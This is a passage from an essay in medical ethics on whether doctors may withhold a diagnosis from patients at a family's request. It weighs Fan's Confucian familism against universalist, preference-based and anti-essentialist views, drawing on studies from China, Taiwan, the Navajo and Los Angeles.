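In Taiwan, a single relative who disagrees can keep a dying patient on treatment. Rasmussen, citing another chapter, notes that hospices there will not accept an order to withhold resuscitation without the consensus of all known relatives, because they fear endless protests from anyone left out. An earlier version of Taiwan's hospice law required an ethics committee to approve such family decisions. The committees turned down reasonable requests because their members feared accusations from relatives who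 disagreed, and legislators removed the requirement in 2012.

Those patients could no longer speak for themselves. If a competent patient disagrees with her relatives, Fan expects the doctor to favour whichever side better protects her medical interest. A doctor who sides with the relatives must persuade her rather than coerce her, unless the case is urgent. This protects her against forced treatment, but it also returns considerable power to the doctor, whose paternalism Fan and Li wanted to distinguish from their own view. Medical interest is also a narrow standard, since it gives no weight to wishes such as seeing a brother abroad before she dies.

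The fallback right has a similar weakness, since it depends on a doctor, who hears mostly from the relatives, noticing that something is wrong. In the Chinese interviews by Li, Walker and Nie, doctors normally gave way when a family insisted on secrecy, though some resisted when secrecy put the patient's treatment at risk. The right would therefore give little help to a patient whose relatives look after her health but ignore her wishes.

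Such relatives need not be callous. *Who defines good and bad?* (2026) reports that patients' wishes in Chinese palliative care are often absorbed into the collective will of the family. A patient may hope for comfort and a dignified death. Her children may show the doctor plenty of concern for her and still insist on more treatment, because they believe that filial piety, the duty to honour and care for one's parents, requires it.

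Rasmussen applies this point to women. She argues that men have decided for women through most of history, often claiming to do it for their good, and that most families are still likely to be patriarchal. She would not impose individual decision-making on East Asia, but she wants the default in Western countries to let a person leave her family out of the decision. In 2000, Fan himself left for further study whether the practice differs between male and female patients, whether it changes when the patient is head of the family, and, most importantly in his view, whether relatives may refuse treatment for a competent patient without consulting her.

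Fan's fullest answer on abuse concerns patients in a persistent vegetative state. He has heard of Chinese families who kept such patients on ventilators for years to keep privileges that the government granted while the patients lived. He replies that similar abuse can occur under the individualist model, because a patient may demand that doctors keep him alive whatever happens. This reply is weak, because nobody is exploiting a patient who asks to be kept alive. Shui Chuen Lee, writing about Taiwan in the same book, gives a better reply, which is that relatives at the bedside can stop professionals from abusing patients who are weak and alone. This is a strong reason to include the son in the discussion, but it doesn't justify letting him exclude his mother.

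### Whether harmony requires agreement

The objections so far could come from liberals, but some Confucians object too. Kwan, in *On Family Determination in Reconstructionist Confucianism* (2021), argues that Fan has misread the ideal of harmony. In the classical texts, as Kwan reads them, harmony requires people with distinct moral personalities to coordinate and cooperate peacefully. They do not have to agree, and each should do what she believes is right, even if her relatives want something else. On this reading, a family that insists on one decision loses the differences that harmony is supposed to bring together.

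Kwan also argues that a right to self-determination does not separate people from their families, just as a wife's right to divorce does not make a good marriage less affectionate. The right only gives people the option of withdrawing, which they will mostly use when the relationship has become destructive.

Yu reaches a similar conclusion from the duties attached to family roles. He tells of a man in 1393 who promised the gods that he would kill his three-year-old son if his sick mother recovered. She recovered, and he killed the boy. A local official proposed to honour him for filial piety, but the emperor condemned the killing as a destruction of human relationships. Yu thinks the man was calculating, giving his mother the most weight and his son almost none, when he should have asked what he owed to each. As Yung summarises Yu's account, a parent should put a child's long-term interest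 ahead of the child's freedom to choose, but a child should put a parent's freedom to choose first. On that view, the son in the corridor has his priorities reversed. Yung doubts that Yu has justified these priorities, and asks whether an adult child may never set them aside for a sick father's sake.

Fan replied to Kwan in *Which Confucianism? And What Liberty?* (2021). Fan concedes that the classical texts do not directly contain his notion of family determination, but finds support for it in their broader teaching on the family and in the rituals they record. Pfister, in *Rethinking Reconstructionist Confucianism's Rethinking*, complains that Fan relies on the earliest forms of Confucianism and neglects many later ones. Fan also accuses Kwan of assuming liberal individualism from the start. He holds that Confucians find out what is right by deliberating as a family, and that Kwan therefore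 should not contrast the family's decision with the person's own moral judgement.

The reply is most useful for clarifying who has authority. Fan says that on important matters the individual and the family each hold a veto, which rules out both domination by parents and decisions by the individual alone. In the 2015 collection, Rui Deng had proposed a similar rule for medical experiments, under which a family could stop a relative from taking part in a significant trial but could never make her take part.

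Giving both the patient and the family a veto works well enough for an experiment or an operation, which does not happen unless both agree, but it works badly for information. If the son vetoes disclosure, his mother cannot object, because she does not know that anything is being kept from her. Nor can she use her veto over the operation properly if she thinks the surgeon is removing a harmless lump. So if Fan is serious about the patient's veto, he seems to need a rule that patients normally learn their diagnosis, and Fan and Li's defence of lying could then cover only exceptional cases.

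### Whether the two principles share nothing

Fan calls the two principles incommensurable, meaning that they share no abstract content. His contrasts show only that they conflict, which is a weaker claim. If one doctor says that the mother must hear her diagnosis and another says that her family may keep it from her, they are giving opposite answers to the same question.

On Fan's own account, both principles also share a rule that outsiders must not control whoever has the right to decide. His East Asian principle forbids outsiders to place "controlling constraints" on decisions that a family has made harmoniously, and he compares the family's standing towards doctors and the state with that of the individual in the West. This gives universalists little support, because the shared rule doesn't settle who has the right to decide, and the mother needs protection from her son at least as much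 as from the hospital.

In 1997, Fan's East Asian principle allowed a family to override a competent man's refusal of treatment. By 2015 he was saying that doctors and relatives must persuade such a patient, not coerce him, and by 2021 that the patient holds a veto. If the patient does hold a veto, the East Asian and Western principles both forbid doctors to treat a competent adult who refuses, at least outside emergencies. The two principles would then share some content about individuals, which is hard to reconcile with Fan's original claim that they share none.

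Fan's discussion of truthfulness supports the same conclusion. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Lutheran priests taught their children to tell everyone the truth at all times, while traditional Bantu parents taught theirs not to tell it to strangers, who might use it to bewitch the family. MacIntyre commented that both codes acknowledge the virtue of truthfulness. Fan grants that all cultures think people should generally tell the truth, but he calls this useless because they disagree about when to do so. His objection is that the shared norm is too general to guide a doctor. Beauchamp would agree that it is general, which is why he relies on specification.

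Even a wholly separate East Asian principle would not be enough to justify the son's request. In *Breaking bad news*, Tse, Chong and Fok (2004) examined Chinese philosophy, sociological studies and traditional Chinese medicine, and concluded that Chinese views on autonomy and on avoiding harm do not justify keeping the truth from patients. A family can include the patient in its decisions, so family authority alone does not require secrecy. Fan defends secrecy by adding that news of a terminal illness isolates the patient and harms both her and her relatives. Evidence about patients, rather than Confucian ethics, would have to show whether this is true.

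## The view that each person should be asked

A doctor who cannot tell whether bad news would harm a patient can ask her how much she wants to know. Benjamin Freedman, a bioethicist at McGill University in Montreal, proposed this in *Offering Truth* (1993), an article about cancer patients whose families want doctors to keep the diagnosis from them. He thought a doctor should offer such a patient the truth, telling her as much as she wants to know, but neither force it on her nor help to hide it.

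On the preference-based view that grew out of such proposals, a competent patient has a right to know and a right to decide, and she may hand over either. She can hear her diagnosis, decline to hear it or have the doctor tell her son instead, but her son may not make that choice for her without her consent. In 2006 the AMA's ethics council similarly wrote that doctors must offer all patients the opportunity to receive relevant information and should then follow their preferences as far as practicable.

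### How to ask

The doctor should ask early. The AMA wants patients to state their preferences before the information becomes available, and I.M. Matters (2008), a publication for American internists, uses the term "preventive ethics" for asking at the beginning. In the invented case, the doctor should have asked the mother when he ordered the biopsy. He could have said that some patients like to hear every result themselves and others would rather he spoke to a relative, and then asked which she preferred. Asking early is especially valuable when the disease may later take away the patient's capacity to answer, as a brain tumour can.

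He should also ask separately about the diagnosis, the prognosis and the decisions. The mother might want to know what the illness is but not how long she is likely to live, and she might want her son to choose between treatments. Another patient might want every figure and still leave the choice to someone else. *Staging prognostic discussions about glioblastoma* (2026), which concerns an aggressive brain cancer, suggests asking patients whether they want to hear about their condition directly or have relatives as the main contact "for information and decisions". That wording is simple, but a woman who wants her daughter to break the news but wants to make the decisions herself has no good way to answer it.

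Next, the doctor writes down the name of the person he may tell, since "the family" may be several people who disagree. He also records what that person may decide. The note also protects the doctor. In *Negotiating a Request for Nondisclosure*, Cochella and Pedersen (2003) concluded that American doctors are not liable for keeping bad news from a patient who has clearly said she does not want it, and they advised doctors to document thoroughly and promptly.

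Finally, he asks again, because the mother's first answer may not hold. Before the biopsy she was declining news that might have been trivial, which is poor evidence of whether she would want to know six months later that she is dying. Her permission to withhold information also lapses whenever she asks a direct question. The glioblastoma article advises doctors to tell relatives that they respect the family's values but will not lie to the patient. In *Inpatient end-of-life care delivery*, a Canadian study of South Asian families, palliative care doctors withheld information only when patients had refused it or wanted it to go through relatives, and felt bound to answer truthfully if a patient asked what was wrong.

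Doctors can easily start telling patients a diagnosis before asking whether they want to hear it. *Care Across Cultures* (Segal and Hodges, 2012) describes an 85-year-old Russian man in a hospital in Portland, Oregon, whose scan showed that cancer had spread to his spine. The doctor asked to see him alone, but his daughter refused to leave. When the doctor began to mention cancer, she begged him to stop, saying, "Doctors in Russia would never do such an unkind thing!" The doctor insisted. The old man talked with his daughter in Russian and then said, "Doctor, we want to do what is best."

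His answer does not show how much he wanted to know, because nobody had asked him. Segal and Hodges think the doctor moved too quickly. In their view, he should have found out whom to speak to, listened to the daughter's worries in private, and then worked out with her how to ask her father what he wanted to know and whether he was content with how the family made decisions. A private talk with the daughter need not breach her father's confidentiality, provided the doctor listens and does not disclose the scan results.

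### What each side gains and gives up

The procedure appeals to people on both sides because it permits family decision-making without assuming that the patient wants it. If the mother says, "Talk to my son", the hospital can handle her care almost exactly as a familist would like. If she says, "Tell me", the hospital gives her the information that a universalist thinks she is owed.

Familists have to give up more than universalists, though. Universalists such as Beauchamp already accept delegation, so the procedure mainly adds a duty to find out whether the patient wants to delegate. Familists have to accept that relatives' authority comes from the patient's permission, and Nash objects to asking for that permission at all. The preference-based view is therefore neutral about how a family should live, but shares the universalist position on where a family's authority comes from. A familist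 who follows Yuen in requiring that the patient be committed to the family's approach has less to give up, since asking the patient is the obvious way to find out whether she is committed to it.

Some universalists would also have to compromise, because the view lets patients choose not to know. The AMA council wanted doctors to educate patients and their representatives about the importance of disclosure, but a patient who has just declined to hear her results might take this as a sign that she chose wrongly. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reported on a study of childhood cancer in which most patients and parents thought doctors should ask in advance what they wanted to hear. One parent called it "a good way to invite the truth in". Oncologists were divided. Yet most of the parents and oncologists also favoured disclosing the diagnosis to families who had not asked for it or did not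 want it, so they would not have let every answer bind the doctor. Parents deciding for a child may feel less free to choose ignorance than an adult deciding for herself.

### A trial in Taiwan

Researchers at Chang Gung University in Taiwan are testing whether asking cancer patients about their preferences in writing improves their conversations with doctors. Before a consultation, patients complete a one-page form about how much they want the doctor to disclose, what they need from the conversation and what they would like to ask. The researchers encourage them to hand it to the doctor at the start. Patients in the comparison group get a blank sheet on which they can write questions or concerns. Because both groups have a chance to prepare, any difference between them should come mostly from the structured questions.

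According to Tundra Space's *One-Page Truth-Telling Aid for Cancer Disclosure*, a directory entry for the trial, the researchers plan to enrol 400 participants and assign the form or the blank sheet according to the doctor's group. They will measure patients' satisfaction with the explanation, patients' distress, and doctors' confidence, and will follow up after three and six months. The trial began in November 2025, was still recruiting in July 2026, and is due to finish in July 2027. It has no results yet.

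Even if the trial clearly succeeds, it will leave part of the preference-based view untested, because a patient may be satisfied with a consultation even when her daughter told her what to write on the form. The trial also takes place in consultations where doctors are going to discuss cancer with the patient, so it will provide little evidence about people whose relatives have prevented that conversation.

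### Whether the question gives the news away

A woman whose doctor suddenly asks how much she would like to know may conclude that the news is bad. Relatives who want to keep it from her can fairly object that asking the question reveals it.

Asking everyone early removes most of this problem. Suppose that one in five women with the mother's symptoms has cancer. If the doctor asks all of them before the biopsy, being asked doesn't change her chance of having cancer, which is still one in five. If he asks only the women whose biopsies have found cancer, she can infer from the question that she has it. Hospitals can therefore make the question routine to protect patients who would rather not know.

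Routine questions come too late for the mother, whose biopsy result is already back, and for the Russian man with the scan. If the doctor asks the mother now, she may guess her diagnosis, but she may also guess it without being asked. *Informed consent in cancer clinical drug trials in China* cites a 2021 survey in which 19.7 per cent of Chinese cancer patients had worked out their diagnosis without anyone telling them directly. Some patients who know then pretend not to, out of concern for the relatives who are trying to protect them. A patient who guesses because her doctor asked can at least ask him for more information or tell him to stop. Asking late is worse than silence for a woman who would never have guessed and would have chosen not to know. But her doctor can't identify her in advance, and if he stays silent for her sake, he also withholds the diagnosis from everyone who wanted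 to be told.

### When relatives press for a waiver

The procedure relies on the patient's answer, which relatives can influence. The ultra-orthodox mother formally made her own choice when she cancelled her meeting with the senior doctor, but she did so only after her husband said he would feel betrayed.

The AMA council asks doctors to make sure that such requests are not coerced. A doctor can see the patient alone for part of a visit and use a professional interpreter, because a daughter who interprets controls what her mother is asked and what the doctor hears. The doctor can also tell the patient that she may change her mind without her relatives finding out, and ask why she prefers not to know. If she says "My son worries less when he is in charge", she is giving her own reason, but "he says I mustn't ask" suggests that she is repeating someone else's.

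None of this gives him a clear test for coercion. If the son threatened to stop paying for treatment unless she left every decision to him, her waiver would be worthless, because he would be using her illness to take over a decision that is hers. If he would only be sad, her wish to spare him is an ordinary reason, and a doctor who discounted it would be treating her affection as a flaw in her judgement. The husband's talk of betrayal falls between these cases, because he made no threat but did turn a question about information into a test of her loyalty.

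A doctor in that position can treat the waiver as provisional and keep offering the information. He should be careful about doing more, since professionals can also apply pressure. One of the Canadian palliative care doctors thought it would probably be unethical to force information "down someone's throat" when the patient had chosen to have a relative filter it. Pressured waivers are a serious weakness in the preference-based view, but they are no reason to leave the patient out. Li and colleagues found that, when unsure whether the family wanted the patient informed, most of the Chinese professionals they interviewed told the family and withheld the news from the patient. Relatives had no need to press these patients for a waiver, since the professionals didn't ask for one.

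### People who want neither plain words nor a secret

The question "Do you want to know your diagnosis?" calls for a yes or a no. Blackhall, Michel and colleagues, who surveyed older people in Los Angeles for *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (1995), drew attention to patients whom neither answer would suit. One was Eliseo Ramirez, a Mexican-born cancer patient in the city, whose interview suggests that he wanted his doctor to speak indirectly, without stating the bad news outright or deceiving him. A patient like him would be told bluntly if he said yes, and would be allowing the doctor to keep the diagnosis from him if he said no.

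The natural reply is to ask patients how they want to be told as well as what they want to know. Segal and Hodges accept gradual, indirect and even non-verbal disclosure where that suits the patient and family. In *Questioning Our Principles*, the anthropologists Sargent and Smith-Morris, who regard individualistic autonomy as a Euro-American value, propose adapting the psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman's method of asking patients to explain their illness in their own terms. A doctor using it would begin by asking what the patient thinks is wrong, what he fears and how his family usually settles important matters. The doctor could then answer in the patient's vocabulary and go no further than the patient does.

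Indirect talk can become deception. *Understanding the Influence of Culture on End-of-Life, Palliative, and Hospice Care* notes that doctors in some cultures use softened language to shield patients from the burden of a terminal diagnosis, and the Jiangsu family who spoke of "just a lump" could have described their words in the same way. The difference is whether the patient can find out more by asking. A doctor who says "a serious growth" lets the patient decide how much to learn if he would answer "yes" to "Is it cancer?", but he has lied if he would answer "no".

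### Where asking may itself do harm

In *Western Bioethics on the Navajo Reservation* (1995), the physician Joseph Carrese and the anthropologist Lorna Rhodes gave a reason to doubt the assumption, shared by the replies so far, that a well-timed, tactful question is harmless. They interviewed 34 Navajo men and women in Arizona, including patients, traditional healers and eight people who worked in Western medicine. They used ethnography to explain how these people reasoned, not to estimate how many Navajos agreed with them.

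Their informants held that thought and language shape reality. Patients and those who treat them should therefore think and speak positively, and a doctor who describes what might go wrong may help bring it about. One woman recalled a surgeon telling her father that he might not wake up from an operation. This was a routine warning to the surgeon, but her father took it almost as a death sentence and never consented.

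Carrese and Rhodes asked 22 of the 34 about advance directives, in which people state what care they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. According to the Catholic Health Association's *Trends and Ideas* (1995), three found the idea somewhat acceptable, and ten would not discuss it because they thought it too dangerous. The study's well-known figure of 86 per cent opposed therefore represents 19 of the 22 people. An American law, the Patient Self-Determination Act, requires hospitals to raise the subject with patients on admission. Patients do not have to sign a directive, but Carrese and Rhodes found the offer itself ethically troublesome.

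Asking earlier does not help, since the danger lies in the words themselves rather than in what a patient might infer from them. Hypothetical wording does not help much either. An advance directive is already hypothetical, and these informants wanted to avoid sentences like "if you became too ill to speak."

Third-person wording works better. In a later article (2000), Carrese and Rhodes advised doctors to find out whether a patient was willing to discuss bad news, to make clear that they meant no harm, and to refer to a third party when discussing it. A sentence such as "Some people with this illness like their daughter to hear the results" does not predict a bad outcome for the listener. A doctor can also ask the patient whom she would like in the room when they talk about her care, without mentioning a bad outcome. That may be enough to establish whom he should tell and who should decide.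 It will not show whether she wants a prognosis, and if she avoids the subject, he has to take that as her answer. Third-person wording also does not solve the father's case, because a surgeon who needs consent to a dangerous operation must eventually tell the patient that it is dangerous for him.

So Carrese and Rhodes show that asking has a drawback that Freedman's approach can reduce but not always remove. They do not show that doctors should assume that every Navajo patient wants silence. They described their informants' outlook as more traditional, though widely held, and wrote that some Navajos may be comfortable with frank discussion of risk and even expect it. The informants who worked for the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that runs many reservation clinics, thought staff somehow had to raise living wills "with every patient".

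People can be reluctant to sign for other reasons. Stanford Geriatrics' *Advance Directives* mentions the historical misuse of signed documents and a belief that families will take care of decisions. It also cites a survey of 50 American Indians over 55 at a city clinic in California, only one of whom had a written directive. He had made it to keep a particular relative out of the decision.

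## The view that no culture speaks with one voice

Anti-essentialists think much writing on medical ethics makes the error of cultural essentialism, which means treating a culture as having one fixed nature that all its members share. The man in California who signed a directive to keep a relative out of his care was an American Indian, and so were the Navajos who told Carrese and Rhodes that such documents were dangerous. Anti-essentialists would not call either attitude the American Indian view and the other a departure from it.

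Jing-Bao Nie, a bioethicist at the University of Otago in New Zealand, developed this view partly by studying truth-telling in China, where he trained in medicine. In the 1980s his teachers told interns to write "Ca" on a cancer patient's card instead of the Chinese character for cancer. Doctors called such secrecy "protective medical treatment".

As Nie reconstructs it, the usual argument is that doctors should not tell Chinese patients directly that they are terminally ill, because people should respect the norms of other cultures and the Chinese norm is to hide a terminal illness from the patient or leave the news to relatives. He thinks this gets the Chinese norm wrong, and that the conclusion would not follow even if the norm were as described.

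### Doctors who told patients they were dying

In *The Fallacy and Danger of Dichotomizing Cultural Differences* (2012), Nie reports a Chinese tradition of telling dying patients the truth that goes back at least twenty-six centuries. His evidence, set out in his book *Medical Ethics in China*, includes biographies of ancient medical sages and of famous physicians from various dynasties. In the West, the Hippocratic writings and the American Medical Association's code of 1847 both favoured concealment, and disclosure became standard only in the 1960s and 1970s or later. Nie suspects that Chinese doctors took up secrecy partly under Western influence, so a Chinese family that asks a doctor to hide a diagnosis today may be defending a partly Western practice.

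Ma, in *Book Review*, admires Nie's book but objects that Nie confuses behaviour with values. According to Ma, Nie treats informed consent as a value when writing about the West, but counts the practice alone as proof of a moral tradition in China. Ma suggests that only the respected doctors may have informed their patients, or that doctors may have done so for quite different reasons from modern ones.

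The encyclopedia article *Medical Ethics, History of South and East Asia* reports that imperial China had no professional body that could have enforced a code of medical ethics. The stated ethics of a few practitioners therefore cannot show what the rest did. The public commonly judged doctors by results and often accused them of greed, so a doctor who announced that a case was hopeless may have been protecting himself from blame.

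Some of the surviving stories are also partly legend. A chronicle compiled in the fourth century BC describes a court physician named He, who visited the ruler of Jin some two centuries earlier and told him that nothing could be done about his illness. The compilers freely invented speeches, so the conversation may never have happened. The historian Miranda Brown has questioned the myths that later medical writers built around such figures. Another of these figures, Bian Que, is an awkward example for Nie. In the legend that Liu discusses, he warns Lord Huan of a serious disease, but the lord suspects him of trying to profit from a patient's fears. On his last visit, Bian Que sees that the lord will soon die and flees the state without telling him.

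Invented stories are poor evidence of what doctors did, but better evidence of what the storytellers admired, which partly answers Ma. In the chronicle, a minister calls Physician He a fine physician and rewards him, although the minister may be praising the diagnosis more than the candour. Both patients were rulers, however, and a doctor who spoke plainly to a lord might still let a farmer's sons decide what their mother heard. The biographies of famous physicians are unlikely to mention such cases. Nie has enough evidence to refute the claim that telling the patient is alien to China, but not enough to show that ordinary families expected it. Fan and Li would also need evidence about ordinary families to call secrecy the Chinese tradition.

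### Communitarian East, individualist West

Nie thinks people misread this history because they divide the world into a communitarian East and an individualist West. They treat a country's dominant practice as its authentic culture and dismiss anyone who disagrees as "un-Chinese". But Daoists, the followers of the ancient philosopher Mozi, the New Culture Movement of the early twentieth century and Chinese socialists all challenged the primacy of the family, while Jews and Christians have given the family an essential place.

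Nie also remembers a dissenter from his own generation, his friend Zou Xinxin, a psychiatrist. When Zou's father was dying of lung cancer in the late 1980s, Zou told him so, though the father's doctors and nurses never did. Zou, a Chinese son who knew nothing of the new Western practice of disclosure, disagreed with the son in the corridor about what a son should do.

Bhakuni (2022), in *Glocalization of bioethics*, makes a related complaint about people who blame culture for practical obstacles. Schuman described medical researchers in poor countries who had to hire police escorts, sit through tea and snacks, and ask village elders or husbands before approaching women. Schuman concluded that informed consent is alien to such societies. Bhakuni replies that none of these facts bears on whether consent is right or wrong as a principle. People can also accept the same principle for different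 reasons. A Hindu doctor might seek a patient's consent because *dharma*, the path of righteousness, requires respect for her, without relying on any theory of individual autonomy.

### Truthfulness in Confucian ethics

Nie bases a case for disclosure on two words in the Confucian classics that roughly mean truthfulness. *Xin*, meaning honesty and faithfulness, appears at least 24 times in the *Analects*, the collected sayings of Confucius. Confucius compares a man without *xin* to a carriage with no bar for yoking the oxen. *Cheng*, or sincerity, matters more in other classics, and *The Doctrine of the Mean* calls it the way of Heaven. Nie takes both words to require at least that people not deceive one another.

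He grants that the duty has exceptions. In the *Analects*, a duke boasts that his people are so upright that a son will testify against a father who has stolen a sheep. Confucius answers that among his own people, fathers and sons conceal each other's misconduct, and that this is uprightness. The son in the corridor could cite this story, but it would not help him much, because the father and son in it hide misconduct from outsiders, not from each other.

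Nie would let a doctor conceal the truth only in exceptional cases, such as a confirmed risk of suicide, and would permit a lie even more rarely. Anyone who wants to withhold the truth must prove the danger. Nie also applies Confucius's version of the Golden Rule, "Do not impose on others what you do not wish for yourself". A son who would want to know about his own cancer should not hide his mother's from her. The rule protects her less if he would prefer not to know.

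Others, including Pang, read the same tradition as allowing silence. Nie calls the familist reading of Confucianism wrong. As an anti-essentialist, he can argue that his reading is better, but he cannot easily claim that it is the only authentic one. He is more consistent when he writes that telling and not telling are equally Chinese and equally Western.

### If secrecy were traditional

Nie would still want doctors to change the practice of hiding terminal illness from patients even if historians proved that Chinese families had always done it. He uses "tyranny of culture" for the idea that a custom is justified because it is genuine, and points out that this idea would also justify slavery and foot-binding. He argues that it conflicts with Chinese tradition too, since Confucians and Daoists put the Way above what people actually do.

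Foot-binding shows that custom alone cannot justify a practice, but it does not show that secrecy is wrong. Nie's case against secrecy relies mainly on claims about harm, such as that it leaves dying patients feeling abandoned and damages their trust in doctors. Only evidence about patients can support these claims. Fan defends the family's authority because he thinks it is right, not merely because it is customary. So Nie's argument works best against people who defend secrecy only by citing culture.

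Nie also goes further than anti-essentialism requires. Like Beauchamp, he thinks some moral standards apply in every culture. The belief that cultures contain disagreement does not by itself give anyone a reason to take the patient's side.

### Who claims to speak for Asia

Governments had a similar argument about political rights in the 1990s. In *Human Rights and Asian Values*, Sen (1997) recalls that several official delegations at the 1993 World Conference on Human Rights in Vienna stressed the differences between Asian and Western values. Singapore's foreign minister warned against using universalism to "deny or mask the reality of diversity". A spokesman for China's foreign ministry stated that "individuals must put the state's rights before their own". Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, championed Asian values and defended authoritarian government as good for economic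 growth.

Leaders such as Lee drew on resentment of Western power to defend the claim that Asia was different. Sen replies that the people whose rights were in dispute were Asians, and that the West's colonial record is no reason to deny them those rights. The Burmese politician Aung San Suu Kyi (2016) likewise thinks it crucial to ask who has the power to define a society's values.

Sen also doubts that Asia has a single set of values for such officials to represent. About 60 per cent of the world's people live there. Even in Japan, which has 124 million people, his almanac counted 112 million Shintoists and 93 million Buddhists, because many Japanese practise both. Confucius, whom authoritarians like to cite, told a disciple who asked how to serve a prince, "Tell him the truth even if it offends him." In the Carnegie Council's *Thinking About Human Rights and Asian Values*, Sen also cites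 Gandhi and the Chinese leader Sun Yat-sen, who both defended democracy and civil rights.

His most useful example on family authority is Akbar, who ruled the Moghul empire in India from 1556 to 1605. Akbar decreed that nobody should interfere with anyone on account of religion, while the Inquisition was active in Europe. He also ordered that a young Hindu woman who had left home for a Muslim lover be forcibly returned to her father's family. A modern Indian could cite Akbar for or against individual choice.

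Sen therefore looks in old texts for parts of the modern idea of freedom, not the whole of it. People can value freedom for some without valuing it for everyone, as Aristotle did when he left out women and slaves. The same distinction applies to Nie's physicians. Stories about doctors who spoke frankly to lords may show that some Chinese writers thought an important man should hear the truth about his illness, but not that they thought his wife should hear the truth about hers.

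A son at a hospital may know his mother far better than any government minister knows a citizen, but it is still worth asking whom the appeal to culture serves. Nie suspects that doctors sometimes tell the family first to spare themselves a painful conversation with the patient. A doctor who is glad to avoid that conversation may still be right that his patient dreads it, but his interest in avoiding it is a reason to check with someone who gains nothing from the arrangement, most obviously the patient.

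### Research that recruits by ethnicity

Critics have made a similar complaint about social research, that it is "desperately seeking difference". Suppose a researcher recruits equal numbers of Korean Americans and European Americans and compares their average answers about disclosure. Any gap she finds will look like a fact about ethnicity. She might have found a larger gap between people who had nursed a dying parent and people who had not, but she did not recruit participants to compare those groups. Blackhall and colleagues also designed their Los Angeles survey to compare ethnic groups.

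The complaint is fair about which differences researchers notice, but recruiting by group does not guarantee that they will find a difference between groups. Bhakuni cites a study of college students in eight countries, including the United States, Mexico, China and Japan. Feeling that they had freely chosen what they did was equally important to students' well-being in every country. This result is only a weak challenge to familists, though, because a woman who happily leaves every medical decision to her son may also feel entirely free.

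### Justifying a practice without general principles

Specker Sullivan, in *Uncovering Metaethical Assumptions in Bioethical Discourse Across Cultures*, thinks universalists and their opponents both wrongly assume that a practice needs a general principle to justify it. She compares Fan with Akira Akabayashi, a physician and ethicist at the University of Tokyo. Akabayashi defends a "family-facilitated" approach, in which the doctor and the relatives discuss how to tell the patient and sometimes do not tell her at all. He presents it as a form of the universal principle of autonomy, whereas Fan appeals to a separate East Asian principle. Both rely on a general principle and disagree only about how widely it holds.

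She thinks neither Akabayashi nor Fan succeeds. Akabayashi considers relational autonomy, which stresses that people become autonomous through their relationships, but this theory does not let a doctor tell relatives first without the patient's explicit consent. Fan suggests that patients who prefer to decide for themselves should say so in advance, but it is unclear what he would do if such a patient's family objected.

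Specker Sullivan would start by asking whether patients expect the doctor to consult their relatives first, whether direct disclosure harms them, and whether they learn the diagnosis in some other way. If the answers showed that the practice was not achieving its purpose, she thinks people should criticise and reconsider it. Philosophers call her position moral particularism, the view that a reason for an action in one case may not be a reason for it in another, so no set of principles can settle cases in advance.

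Beauchamp could answer that specification already makes room for details. Specker Sullivan replies that principlists seldom revise a principle because of what they find. Her own method has a more awkward problem. When she sketches how someone might justify Japanese practice, one reason she includes is that Japanese patients are more likely to suffer psychologically after hearing a terminal diagnosis. Even if that were true on average, it could be false of a particular patient. A particularist who relied on it would be making the kind of inference from group to individual that anti-essentialists warn against.

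### What a doctor may infer

Anti-essentialists can go too far. Averages differ between populations, and saying so is not essentialism. An essentialist also claims that everyone in the group shares a trait, or ought to. Nie accepts that Chinese and Western practice differ. Bhakuni is less careful when she gives "Asians are community oriented" as an example of false essentialism, since many people who say this mean only that it is true more often than not.

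A hospital that ignores such differences still favors the majority. Suppose the staff try to avoid stereotypes by treating every patient identically. They see each patient alone, state the diagnosis plainly and hand over the consent form. This routine suits the majority, for whom the hospital designed it, but it would not have suited the Navajo father who took a surgeon's standard warning almost as a death sentence. The surgeon could have foreseen his reaction only by knowing how some Navajos regard such words. A doctor who refuses to learn anything about groups will fall back on the majority's habits, perhaps without noticing.

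So a doctor should know about such customs and use them to decide what to ask. A doctor who knows that relatives in China often hear the news first can offer the mother that arrangement, which might not otherwise have occurred to him. But he must still ask what she wants, and not assume he knows because she is Chinese. A doctor in Manchester likewise must not assume that an English patient wants to hear everything alone. Nie recommends treating each patient as an individual, with the family contributing to how the doctor handles the information.

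This view leaves many questions open. If a patient arrives too confused to answer, the doctor has to guess what she wants, and the average preference among people like her may be his best guide. The son may still argue that the news would endanger his mother. But he can't settle the matter by saying that people in their culture don't tell patients such news, because she belongs to the same culture and may disagree with him.

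## What patients want and what relatives want for them

The son could reply that his mother probably agrees with him, because most people in their culture would. Researchers have been testing claims like this since the 1990s, mostly with questionnaires about cancer. In China and India, patients are far more likely to want to know their diagnosis than relatives are to want them told. Opinion on disclosing the prognosis varies more from place to place. Many patients who want the facts do not want to decide alone.

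### Older people in Los Angeles

Blackhall and colleagues interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. An interviewer of the same background described a patient whose cancer had spread and could not be cured. The interviewer asked whether the doctor should tell the patient that she had cancer and that she would probably die, and then who should mainly decide whether to put her on machines that would prolong her life for a little while.

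| Group | Tell her the diagnosis | Tell her she will probably die | She decides about the machines | Her family decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% | 21% |
| African American | 89% | 63% | 60% | 26% |
| Mexican American | 65% | 48% | 41% | 45% |
| Korean American | 47% | 35% | 28% | 57% |

At least 90 per cent of every group wanted the doctor to tell the family, so the groups disagreed mainly about whether the doctor should also tell the patient. In every group, support for telling her the prognosis was 12 to 26 percentage points lower than support for telling her the diagnosis.

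The participants were volunteers from senior centres, so these percentages may not hold for all older people in the four groups. A more serious problem is that the interviewers asked about "the patient" rather than "you". A respondent could imagine herself as the patient or as the patient's daughter, and might answer differently in each role.

### Mrs Kim's two answers

Interviews with 20 of the Korean Americans suggest that the difference matters. *A Discourse of Relationships in Bioethics* (Frank, Blackhall and colleagues, 1998) reports these interviews, which were meant to explain a puzzling result from the survey. Among the Korean Americans, 78 per cent had agreed that doctors should never stop life-sustaining machines because there is always the chance of a miracle, compared with 29 per cent of European Americans. Yet when asked to imagine themselves in a coma with no hope of recovery,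 just 14 per cent of Korean Americans wanted resuscitation, almost the same as the 13 per cent of European Americans.

The article focuses on Mrs Kim, a 79-year-old whose survey answers were typical. She would rather die sooner than have treatment prolong a painful life. But she would ask for the same treatment for her husband or child, to see them alive a little longer, and she expected her own sons to decide for her. When the interviewer asked whether this was a contradiction, she agreed but said it was still the right thing to do. Her view of who should decide reflected how she thought a good family behaves, and a doctor who relied on it could easily have given her treatment she did not want.

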